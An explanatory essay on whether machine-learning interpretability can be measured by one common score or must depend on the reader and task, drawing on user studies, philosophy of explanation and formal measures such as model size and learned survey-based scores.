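# Is a model equally interpretable to everyone? Common, personal and domain-specific measures of interpretability

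## What does it mean to measure how interpretable a model is?

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to data, that turns inputs such as a patient's record into an output such as a risk score. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the way a model reaches its outputs. A model can be accurate on test data and still have faults that a person who understood it would catch. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recalls a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken that treatment away.

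Researchers need to measure interpretability to compare models or to have a computer search for interpretable ones. Many give each model a single score, often its size. Whether one score can be valid for every reader and purpose depends on what it is meant to measure, and researchers have meant several different things by interpretability.

### Models to read and models to explain

Suppose a clinic wants to score patients' risk from their age and their diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading). A small formula could do it:

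risk = 0.1 × (age − 40) + 0.05 × (pressure − 80)

A patient aged 60 with a pressure of 90 scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, could do the same job. If the pressure is above 100, the risk is 5. Otherwise, the risk is 3 if the patient is older than 55 and 1 if not, so the same patient scores 3. The clinic could also use a neural network, which passes the two numbers through many layers of weighted sums and might return 2.8. Anyone with access to the network could print out its thousands of weights and still not understand why the answer was 2.8, which is why it is called a "black box".

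The formula and the tree are intrinsically interpretable models, meant to be read directly. Searching for a formula that fits the data is called symbolic regression. The network needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Lipton describes several kinds. A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, that would most affect the output if changed. A local surrogate is a simple linear model that imitates the black box near one case. For the patient above, it might show that each additional year of age adds about 0.1 to the risk, but this may not be true for a patient of 80. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) add in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* that explanations from such methods can look sensible even when the black box is blatantly wrong.

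For a post-hoc explanation, we have to ask both whether the person understands it and whether it accurately describes the model. When the model is itself a readable formula, only the first question applies. Many user studies test post-hoc explanations, so applying their results to readable models requires some caution.

The label "intrinsically interpretable" describes what a model is for and doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees don't deserve the label as whole classes, because a deep enough tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, likewise suggest that a very simple support vector machine (a classifier usually considered a black box) may be more interpretable than a very complex tree.

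### Simulatability and decomposability

Two of Lipton's terms describe more precisely what a reader of a model might be able to do. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) still sorts models by these terms and by a third, algorithmic transparency, which for Lipton concerns how well people understand the training procedure.

Simulatability is how well a person can work out a model's output from its inputs. Lipton's strict version requires the person, given the inputs and the parameters, to step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) turned this into survey questions. One gave the formula (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14), set x₁ to 8 and x₂ to 6.28, and asked which of four numbers was closest to the output. The top of the fraction is 41 and the bottom is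 the cosine of 3.14, which is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. A respondent who has forgotten the value of that cosine would be stuck, even though the formula is short.

Decomposability is how far a person can understand each input, parameter and step of a model separately. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that reads as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The matching question in the survey by Virgolin and colleagues was how the function 5 × √sin(x − 3.14) behaves as x moves from −1 to 1. For negative x, except very close to zero, the sine is positive and the result stays below 5. For positive x, the sine is negative and has no real square root. A respondent can therefore see that the function is bounded but not always defined without calculating any outputs.

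A model can have one property and lack the other. A full decision tree with ten levels of questions contains 1,023 questions, each easy to understand, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. Any one prediction takes only ten answers, which is why Lipton suggests that simulatability may split into two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. Conversely, Virgolin and colleagues show a formula of just six components, (ln|x₁₂| + x₄) × x₄, which is easy to simulate with a calculator, but its parts mean nothing to a reader who does not know what x₄ and x₁₂ stand for.

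Parts of a model that look easy to understand can also mislead. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

He concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks human limits narrow the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. That is enough to rule out enormous models, but it does not help much with ranking two small ones, which is the choice people face when they search for readable models.

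### Three ways to evaluate

Neither term has an agreed test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the possible tests by who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors or learn something new. The baseline is how well people do with an explanation from another person. This method directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive.

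Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay participants can often stand in for experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three such tasks. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. They may predict the model's output for a given input, which they call forward simulation: here is a patient of 60 with a pressure of 90, what does the formula return? Or they may say what would have to change for the output to change, which is counterfactual simulation: what pressure would bring that patient's score from 2.5 to 3? (The answer is 100.)

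Functionally-grounded evaluation scores models without involving people, using a proxy that is easy to compute, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. A year earlier, Bibal and Frénay (2016) had surveyed the literature in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* and found "almost no answer" to whether such quantities match users' understanding.

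Bibal and Frénay drew a simpler contrast, between heuristics and user surveys. Heuristics are numerical proxies for interpretability, such as the number of rules or nodes, which a training algorithm can minimise along with error. But they work poorly for comparing different types of model, because a support vector machine, for example, has no nodes to count. Survey respondents can say which of two models is more understandable whatever their types, but their answers do not by themselves measure interpretability. Bibal and Frénay also point out that respondents see only a drawing or text of a model, and the same model may be clear in one layout and unreadable in another.

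### Preference, felt understanding and performance

A study with people must still choose what to record. Some studies record which model or explanation people prefer. Others ask how well people believe they understand it (their felt understanding), or test what they can do with it (their performance). These measures are easy to confuse because all three are called interpretability. Virgolin and colleagues, for instance, measured preference by asking users to click on whichever of two formulas they found more interpretable.

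*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that people can prefer an explanation that helps them less. Participants looked at pictures of meals and judged whether the fat content exceeded some percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI justified its advice either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, though how well people felt they understood the AI did not differ between the two. When the advice was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% of the time with the ingredients. A researcher who recorded only preference would have picked the explanation with which people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

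The task also affected the results. Another 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, which is a simplified, human-grounded task. (Buçinca and colleagues call it a "proxy task", although people carry it out.) In this group, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, the reverse of the other group's preference, and accuracy was the same with both explanations. The AI's advice was simulated and the experiments covered only food, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

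How well people think they understand something may reflect their familiarity with it more than their actual understanding. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard that showed how fairly an algorithm suggested vacancies to different groups. How well people thought they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their score on a test (0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and more strongly with how familiar they already were with fairness metrics (0.51). Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group, but neither their perceived understanding nor their test score predicted who would. The dashboard clearly displayed the worst-scoring groups, so people could succeed without understanding the metrics. The study tested a dashboard rather than a model,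 but the same could happen with any model whose display shows the answer directly.

Performance also depends on the task used to measure it. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, participants predicted outputs, answered counterfactual questions and looked for errors. They did best at finding errors, though those questions had only two answers to choose from and the others had four or more. The counterfactual questions were the hardest. Without any explanation, participants took 113 seconds on average to answer them, compared with 52 seconds for the prediction questions.

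Combining the measures hides these gaps. Virgolin and colleagues recorded both correctness and confidence in their survey of 334 people, and multiplied the two to get one score for each kind of formula. A formula that people get right 90% of the time with a third of full confidence would then score 30%, the same as one they get right 30% of the time with full confidence. The second is surely more dangerous to put in front of a doctor.

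### One score, or one for each reader and task?

A common measure of interpretability is a function m(model) that gives a model the same score regardless of who reads it or for what purpose. The alternative is a function m(model, user, task), which is defined only for a specific user and task.

Some formal definitions are already closer to the function with more arguments. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) cites a definition under which one model is more comprehensible than another for a given task if a human user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. This definition includes the task but doesn't specify which user. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance in the cells. The table has no separate dimension for the user, and they list the user's expertise among the features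 of the task. Whether interpretability is inherently relative to a person is a philosophical dispute, but the formal question is partly testable, because the two functions lead to different predictions about how people will score.

The literature often calls a common measure a "global measure", which is easy to confuse with a "global explanation". A global explanation covers a whole model, while a local explanation gives the reasons for a single decision. Common and personal measures can each score both kinds of explanation. A personal measure learned from one nurse's answers can score explanations of whole models, and a common measure can score local explanations, for example by counting the features they mention.

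Suppose an engineer and a nurse each try to predict the outputs of a formula and a tree. The figures are invented and cover two alternative cases for the nurse.

| Share of outputs predicted correctly | Formula | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 90% | 80% |
| Nurse, case A | 70% | 60% |
| Nurse, case B | 50% | 70% |

In case A, the engineer does better than the other person with both models, and both people do better with the formula than with the tree. Because this is only a level difference, a common measure that puts the formula above the tree ranks the models correctly for both people. In general, a common ranking is correct for everyone as long as each person's results rise whenever the common score rises, even if everyone has a different scale.

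If a hospital requires readers to predict at least 75% of a model's outputs, both models pass for the engineer and fail for the nurse. No cut-off on m(model) can reproduce this result, because each model has only one score, which would have to be both above and below the cut-off.

Case B is a rank reversal. The engineer does better with the formula and the nurse with the tree, so m(formula) would have to be both greater and smaller than m(tree), which is impossible for any function of the model alone. Averaging hides the reversal and makes the "common" ranking depend on whom the researcher recruits. With one engineer and one nurse, the tree averages 75% and the formula 70%, but with three such engineers and one nurse, the formula averages 80% and the tree 77.5%. The same problem arises with one person and two tasks if the formula is better for predicting outputs and the tree for finding errors.

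In a third case, between these two, the nurse might score 70% on the formula and 69% on the tree. The nurse and the engineer would still have a common ranking, but the formula's advantage would shrink from ten points to one. A clinic that had to give up some accuracy to use the formula would then have good reason to do so for the engineer but hardly any for the nurse.

It is also easy to see a reversal where there is none. If the nurse answered 20 questions about each model, 50% and 70% are 10 and 14 correct answers, and chance could well produce that gap. With 100 questions about each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The engineer's gap has to be real too, because a reversal is a claim about both people.

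## Is interpretability a property of the model or a relation to a user and a task?

A rank reversal would show that we have to specify the reader or the task when we measure interpretability. Long before machine learning, philosophers of science had a similar argument about whether an explanation can be good in itself or only good for someone. Their answers are easier to compare when applied to one small model.

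Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether the police will arrest someone within two years, using three rules that apply in order:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
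3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate on these data as COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in American courts that takes in more than 130 factors.

### Explanation with and without an audience

Carl Hempel, one of the most influential twentieth-century writers on scientific explanation, thought of an explanation as an argument. General laws and particular facts are the premises, and a statement of what happened follows from them. Take a 19-year-old man with no prior offences. The first rule serves as the law, his age and sex are the facts, and the prediction of arrest follows. (This explains the model's prediction, not why the police arrest young men.)

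Hempel accepted that the same argument may enlighten one person and baffle another, but he thought its quality, like the validity of a mathematical proof, did not depend on the reader. By that standard, the rule list explains its predictions, and so does a printout of every weight in a neural network, because the output follows just as strictly from the weights. Hempel's standard rules out false explanations, but it doesn't distinguish readable models from unreadable ones.

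In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen instead treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Context determines which question someone is asking, partly by supplying a contrast. If someone asks why the model predicted arrest for a man and not for his twin sister, who also has no prior offences, the right answer is that he is male. If they ask why it predicted arrest for him and not for his 30-year-old brother, who has no prior offences either, the right answer is that he is 19. The man, the rules and the prediction are the same in both cases, but the right answer changes. "Because of his prior offences" would still be false no matter who asked, since he has none.

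In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) offer a criterion of intelligibility that they call "essentially contextual". A theory is intelligible to scientists in some context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. They meant scientific theories, but the idea also applies to the rule list. Someone used to chains of "if" and "otherwise" can see at a glance that sex makes no difference after the age of 20. It is harder to spot that, for a woman with three prior offences, the model predicts no arrest at 20, arrest at 21 and no arrest again at 24. A reader could simulate the model by applying every rule correctly and still miss this pattern, though recognising it would count towards intelligibility under de Regt and Dieks's criterion.

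Their criterion also allows intelligibility to change over time. A court's staff might find the list baffling at first and easy to understand after some training, even though the model hasn't changed. A function m(model) would return the same score before and after the training.

In *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009), de Regt argues against Hempel that science needs these pragmatic aspects of explanation to achieve its epistemic aims. The two positions are easier to combine than this suggests. Whether a prediction follows from the rules doesn't depend on the reader, but readers differ in whether they can see what else follows. Interpretability clearly depends on the reader in this way, though how much a measure has to include about the person remains open.

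### Six roles around a loan system

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a system "opaque relative to a cognitive agent" at a given time if that agent doesn't know all of the system's epistemically relevant elements. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes these elements to be the steps or states that the agent could cite to explain an output. Rudin classes COMPAS as a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The same model is therefore opaque to a judge while it is readable to its owner.

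In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) define interpretability as the level to which an agent gains, and can use, the information that a system provides. They sort agents into six roles. Zednik uses one of their examples, a system that estimates whether a loan applicant will default, to match these roles to different questions. "What" questions concern which outputs go with which inputs, "why" questions concern what those outputs reflect in the world, and "how" questions concern how the system gets from inputs to outputs.

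| Role | In the loan system | What they need to know | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Developers | What to change to make the system more accurate or less biased | How |
| Operators | Staff who enter applications | What to enter and which output to pass on | What |
| Executors | Senior staff responsible for lending decisions | Whether an output of 0.794 means a high risk | Why |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Why the lender refused and what would lower the risk score | Why |
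| Data-subjects | Earlier applicants whose records the developers used | How their data affect the outputs | Why |
| Examiners | Regulators and ombudsman staff | Whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a risk | Why |

A bank teller who doesn't know to enter dates of birth as YYYYMMDD can't operate the system, and a complete account of its weights would not help. A developer who knows only the date format can't improve the system. Tomsett and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations, which give the cause of an output, from transparency, which is information about a system's workings and training data. They think creators and examiners need both. Data-subjects never see the outputs, so only transparency matters to them, while executors who don't operate the system get little from transparency.

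The roles can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. Rudin is less sympathetic, because people should be able to improve a well-designed credit score only by becoming better borrowers. Even so, a developer who tries to maximise "interpretability" without saying for whom may help one party at the expense of another.

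But this argument does not justify a personal measure. A role combines a task, a level of access and some typical background knowledge. If people in the same role understood models alike, six functions, one per role, would be enough, and knowing who the user is would add nothing. Differing needs also don't imply a rank reversal, since the applicant and the regulator might both do best with the same short scorecard. Zednik acknowledges that individuals in the same role may differ in background knowledge, training and preferences, but sets those differences aside.

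Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, say that interpretability varies from one person to another for the same problem. Their example is a chest X-ray that a radiologist can interpret but a cardiologist may not be able to. The analogy is plausible, but it is about reading an image rather than a model, and they report no test of it. It also describes only one reader doing better than the other. To show that their order can reverse, we would need a second kind of image that the cardiologist reads better.

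Other philosophers start from what the audience should gain. Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that methods for explaining models lack a clear goal until we know what it means for someone to understand a model. He also thinks that a simplified model can produce understanding without being strictly true of the original. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson, in *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), a paper on medical AI, treat explanation as communication that succeeds to the extent that it lets an audience draw the inferences it needs for its purpose. If a lender tells an applicant that her debts counted most against her, she can infer that paying some of them off should help. The same explanation is of little use to a developer who wants to know how the system combines debt with income.

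This gives us a fairly clear test, which is to ask what inferences people can draw. But the inferences also have to be true. Rudin describes a criminal-risk score that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race, a second model could imitate most of the score's predictions with a rule that cites race instead. A defendant given that rule as an explanation could draw many inferences from it, but those about how the score works would be wrong. So an explanation's content and wording can depend on its audience, but the audience can't make it accurate.

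### Does the domain settle it?

Rudin doesn't mention roles but writes that "interpretability is a domain-specific notion," so there can't be an all-purpose definition. Interpretable models usually have a constrained form, either to make them useful to a person or to respect what people know about the field. A monotonicity constraint, for example, could prevent predicted risk from falling as the number of prior offences rises.

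The definition of interpretability depends partly on the type of data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues contrast tables, in which each variable (age, number of past strokes) means something by itself, with images and sound, in which a single pixel or sample doesn't. A short list of variables is a good start for interpreting a model of tabular data, but a reader would learn almost nothing from a short list of pixels, so a model for images may need visual explanations instead.

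Vocabulary is another reason. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) holds that people should be able to describe a model in the terms of the field where they use it, without terms from outside that field. It also notes that "it must make sense to the domain expert" isn't an operational requirement, and raises the question of what to do in a field with little theory, such as predicting the ratings of new films, or one where experts hold very different opinions. When experts disagree, it is hard to replace the user with the domain, because naming the field doesn't tell us whose understanding to measure.

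Rudin's method for finding short rule lists and similar models makes her position more precise. The algorithm looks for the model with the lowest value of

error + λ × size

where error is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, size is for example the number of rules, and λ is how much error we would accept to remove one rule. With λ = 0.01, a fourth rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose (these figures are invented) that three rules give an error of 34.5% and four rules give 34%. The totals are 0.345 + 0.03 = 0.375 and 0.34 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the algorithm keeps the shorter list.

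This formula has no term for the reader. People choose λ and the definition of size to suit the field, and the model then gets the same score whether the reader is a judge, a defendant or an auditor. Rudin denies that one measure suits every domain, but in practice she uses a common measure within each domain. Her claim does not support a personal measure, though researchers sometimes cite both under the heading of "subjectivity".

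Users do have a role earlier, when interpretability is being defined. Rudin and colleagues recommend producing many interpretable models and having domain experts choose between them, because the experts' reasons help to refine the definition. The measure is then learned from a few people and applied to a whole field, which is safe only if those people are typical of the field.

### What people have in common

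Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher defend a position closer to Hempel's in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021). They argue that familiar accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks as they do elsewhere, so a network is explainable however complex it is. They treat interpretation as a further step, in which someone uses one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. The full set of weights could explain why a network gave a patient a risk of 2.8, and a local surrogate would be an interpretation of that explanation.

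Separating the truth of an explanation from its readability is helpful, but it doesn't justify a common measure of interpretability. Such a measure is supposed to score how easy an explanation is to understand, which depends on who is reading it.

A defender of common measures can make a better argument by accepting that interpretability is a relation and adding that people are much alike. Whether a mushroom is edible depends on who eats it, but human digestion varies so little that one field guide works for nearly everyone. Human memory might also vary little enough for one measure of interpretability to work for most people. Rudin treats sparsity (using few variables or terms) as a useful measure for tabular data because people can handle only about seven "cognitive entities" at once, give or take two.

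As Lipton noted, human limits rule out enormous models for everyone. The interpretability of smaller models depends on what a reader counts as one entity. Suppose one formula combines four clinical indices, such as body mass index, and another combines six everyday quantities, such as age and hours of sleep. A nurse who knows the indices has four things to keep in mind with the first formula and six with the second. A reader who doesn't know them must break each index into its parts, and body mass index alone contains weight, height and a square. If the four indices have ten parts in total, the first formula is harder for this reader and exceeds a limit of seven entities, while the second doesn't. The nurse and this reader therefore rank the formulas in opposite orders, even though they have the same memory capacity.

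So a shared limit on memory supports a common measure only among people who also share a vocabulary. That could still cover many cases, such as all the nurses on a ward. We need user studies, rather than philosophy, to find out how often readers differ enough to reverse a ranking and how well simple counts predict what readers can do.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to include the user in a mathematical definition of interpretability. It defines interpretability for a "target entity" h, which may be an expert, a group, an idealised user or another AI. It focuses on entities with a fixed vocabulary, a way to judge how far each word applies to a case, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable for such an entity if it meets three premises.

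The first premise is that each concept means the same thing in the model as it does to h. Barbiero and colleagues require only that the two order cases the same way, so whenever a change to a case makes h think a concept applies more, the model's score for that concept must also rise. Suppose a judge takes "prior offences" to mean convictions, but the data behind the rule list count arrests. One defendant has four arrests and one conviction, and another has two arrests and two convictions. The judge ranks the second defendant higher on prior offences, but the model ranks the first higher. The list therefore fails the first premise for this judge, even though the judge recognises every word in it.

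The second premise is that the output depends only on those shared concepts. If c₁ to cₙ are the concepts, the model must have the form f(c₁, …, cₙ). The rule list satisfies this premise for anyone who shares its concepts of age, sex and prior offences. Barbiero and colleagues also tested the written reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 produces alongside its answers. On a scale from 0 (the premise holds) to 1 (the worst possible violation), the reasoning scored above 0.8. The text that users could read was therefore largely separate from what determined the model's next word.

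Third, the model must combine the concepts in a way that h can handle. Barbiero and colleagues express this through changes that should leave the function the same. Suppose h can reason only about straight lines. Then replacing the function's value at any point with the average of its values at equal distances above and below that point should change nothing. For f(c) = 2c at c = 3, the values one step either side are 8 and 4, which average to 6, and f(3) is 6. For f(c) = c², the values are 16 and 4, which average to 10 rather than 9, so h can't handle this function. A statistician who is comfortable with quadratics would have a different h, which permits a wider set of functions.

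A model can do well on the second premise and badly on the third. Steerling-8B is a language model built around roughly 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels. Barbiero and colleagues found that its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of them. They concede that a person would still struggle to inspect that many, and the predictions got worse when they cut the number to 16.

The three premises have the same form for every entity of this kind, and the same procedure turns them into tests. The vocabulary, the meanings of the words and the set of manageable functions vary with h. Barbiero and colleagues argue that once these are fixed, we can check formally whether a model is interpretable, without a user study. People are needed to choose the premises and to judge how best to display the model. In the notation used earlier, Barbiero and colleagues replace m(model) with m(model,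 h), so two users with the same h must get the same result. The task is not a separate argument of the function, but they allow the choice of premises to vary with it.

I would not read this as proof that user studies are dispensable once h is known, and the theory itself gives reasons for caution.

Barbiero and colleagues assume the three premises without deriving them from evidence about readers, and they leave open whether the list is complete. Their experiments compared models against known orderings, such as images of increasing redness, and against software-extracted concepts, but not against the judgements of particular people. Only a study with people could show whether readers who fit a given h can predict a model that meets all three premises. If they could not, either the description of h or the premises would be wrong.

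The theory is also more informative about perfect models than imperfect ones. Each premise gives a separate measure of how far a model violates it. If one model matches the user's concepts better and another combines them more simply, the premises don't determine which is more interpretable for h. Someone still has to decide how to weigh the two, and users may well differ about that too.

### Relative is not the same as subjective

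Writers on both sides often move from the claim that interpretability is relative to a user to the claim that it is merely subjective. University of Pittsburgh Press, in its summary of *Scientific Understanding*, describes Hempel as dismissing understanding as "subjective and pragmatic", as if the two words belonged together. Leblanc (2023) goes furthest in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, arguing that interpretability is "an opinion" because it depends on how a judge makes sense of a model and on the judge's preferences.

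The inference fails because interpretability can depend on the user without being a matter of opinion. Whether a shoe fits depends on the foot, but the wearer can still misjudge the fit. Similarly, whether the nurse can predict a formula's outputs is a fact about the nurse and the formula, and we can estimate it reasonably well with enough test questions. People can also be wrong about their own understanding, as some users of the fairness dashboard were, which could hardly happen if understanding were just an opinion. Leblanc's definition fits this view better than his conclusion does, since he ties interpretability to a given person's capacity to understand a model's decision process, and we can test that capacity.

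Dhurandhar and colleagues, in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), show that a relative definition of interpretability need not rely on human opinion. They call interpretability "not an absolute concept" and define it relative to a target model, which may or may not be a person. Tomsett and colleagues explain that this definition measures interpretability by how well the target performs on a specific task.

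Some facts that bear on interpretability don't depend on the user. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls the notion "fairly subjective", but also reports that the paths people read off decision trees as explanations can contain any amount of redundancy. Suppose a tree first checks whether a patient is over 55 and then, on both branches, predicts high risk if the blood pressure is above 100. The path for a patient of 60 with a pressure of 110 includes age, but the pressure alone determines the prediction. The age condition is redundant for every reader, though whether it misleads someone depends on who is reading.

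Interpretability depends partly on what we want the reader to be able to do, and evidence can't decide that. A court could require that defendants understand their own scores, that judges spot errors, or both, and people can give reasons for and against each choice. Once the court has chosen, how well someone meets the requirement is no more subjective than the result of a driving test.

### Preferring a model and understanding it

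A second inference is that if users prefer different models, they also understand different models. Including preferences in the definition of interpretability, as Leblanc does, makes this inference easier to draw, and so does refining a definition from the models that experts choose. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* separates preference from understanding by distinguishing plausibility, roughly how readily people accept a rule as an explanation, from comprehensibility.

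People can prefer different models even when they understand both equally well. The first rule in the rule list applies only to men. One judge may object to using sex in this way and prefer a version without it, while a colleague prefers the original, even though both can predict every output of both lists. They disagree about fairness, but a measure learned from their choices would wrongly record a difference in interpretability. Such a measure could also miss a real difference. Two people may both pick the shorter list, one because she can follow it and the other because it looks less intimidating.

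Someone may even reject a model because they understand it. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) cites a principle from Rudin and colleagues that interpretable models don't necessarily create trust and could also enable distrust. The judge who objects to the first rule can do so because she can read it.

Preferences are still some evidence, because people who find one formula hard to follow will often choose the other, particularly if the researcher asks which they could use more easily rather than which they like. The evidence is stronger if the same people also do better with the model they chose. To check this, a researcher would have to record both their choices and their answers on the same pair of models.

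## How well do common measures predict what people can do with a model?

A common measure is useful for choosing between models if people can do more with the models it ranks higher. Researchers can test this by giving people the same tasks with several models and comparing the results with the measure's ranking. Bibal and Frénay found hardly any such evidence in 2016, but later studies have provided some, mostly for measures that count the parts of a model or the steps it takes to use one.

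### What the measures count

The most common measure is size, such as the number of nodes in a tree, or the number of variables, constants and operations in a formula. Size depends on how someone writes the model. For example, x × x × x has five parts, but x³ has three (the variable, the power and the constant), even though they are the same function. Sparsity often means the number of different inputs a model uses, which is one in both cases.

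An operation count measures the work needed for a single prediction. Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) used a program to count every operation as a model ran on a given input in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. In one decision tree, following a path of five questions took 17 operations and following a path of ten took 32. A full ten-level tree is 33 times the size of a full five-level one but takes less than twice as many operations per prediction, so size and operation counts correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. In an uneven tree, the count also varies between patients, so a score for the whole tree has to be an average over patients.

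A third approach measures how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model. Pablo Barceló and colleagues studied how quickly this work grows as models get larger in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). Answering one of their questions means finding the smallest set of input values that guarantees the output. For a patient whom a model labels high-risk, this might be the blood pressure alone. Answering another means counting the ways of filling in a patient's missing values that would lead to a given output.

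Counting the ways to fill in missing values is easy for decision trees, but there is no known fast method for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Finding the smallest sufficient set of values can be done quickly for linear classifiers but is NP-hard for trees, which means that there is probably no fast method that always works. So even with no people involved, whether trees or linear models rank as more interpretable depends on the question. These results concern the worst case for large models, so they are not much help in ranking models that are small enough to read. A nurse, for example, can find the smallest sufficient set in a three-question tree by looking at it.

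None of these measures takes the reader into account, but the definition by Dhurandhar and colleagues includes whoever the model is supposed to help. As *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* summarises it, a model is δ-interpretable for a target if information from the model can improve the target's performance by a factor of δ. If a nurse misjudges 20 patients in 100 without help and 10 after studying a formula, her errors have fallen by a factor of 2. If an engineer goes from 20 errors to 16 with the same formula, the factor is only 1.25.

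Under this definition, the formula has no interpretability score until a reader is specified. Researchers could turn the definition into a common measure by always using the same standard reader, but they would then have to show that the results hold for other readers. The definition also includes kinds of help that don't require much understanding. A formula might improve the nurse's judgements by reminding her to check a patient's age, even if she couldn't predict any of its outputs.

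### A formula learned from survey answers

A formula's size counts a sine the same as a plus sign, although most people probably find sines harder. Virgolin and colleagues used their survey to estimate how much each kind of part affects interpretability.

The researchers randomly generated 1,000 formulas from up to four variables, a few constants and eight operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, square roots, sines and cosines). They prepared 1,000 questions about simulatability and 1,000 about decomposability, each with four options. They recruited 334 respondents through university departments, Reddit and Twitter. Each respondent answered four random questions of each type, for a total of 2,672 answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

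With 2,000 questions, this comes to little more than one answer per question, which is far too few to score each formula separately. Virgolin and colleagues therefore pooled the answers about formulas that had the same values for four features:

- size, which counts variables, constants and operations
- the number of operations
- the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines
- the number of consecutive compositions of non-arithmetic operations, where one acts directly on the result of another.

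Each pool's label was the product of correctness and confidence, with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the lowest confidence rating counts as 0, a pool in which everyone answered correctly but chose that rating would score 0. The study treated simulatability and decomposability equally and combined the two kinds of answer.

After they dropped pools with fewer than ten answers, 73 samples remained. They fitted a linear model to these, and the result is itself a short formula:

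score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive compositions of non-arithmetic operations

The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ has five variables and four plus signs, so its size is 9 and its score is 79.1 − 1.8 − 2 = 75.3. The formula sin(cos(x)) has a size of only 3, but both operations are non-arithmetic, so it scores 79.1 − 0.6 − 1 − 6.8 = 70.7 before any deduction for compositions. The final score is 66.2 if a sine of a cosine counts as one composition, or 61.7 if each function in the chain counts. Virgolin and colleagues' description of the feature fits either reading.

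| Formula | Size | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ | 9 | 75.3 |
| sin(cos(x)) | 3 | 66.2 or 61.7 |

The formula sin(cos(x)) is more interpretable than the sum when measured by size, but less interpretable when measured by the learned score. Both are common measures, so people who agree that one score should hold for everyone can still disagree about which formula is easier to understand.

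The learned score is based on people's answers, but it fits them only moderately well. Virgolin and colleagues tested it by leaving out one sample at a time and predicting it from the other 72, giving more weight to samples with unusual scores. The learned score accounted for about 55% of the variation between samples (R² = 0.545). Its average error was 26%, larger than the gap between the two formulas in the table, so it provides only weak grounds for ranking them.

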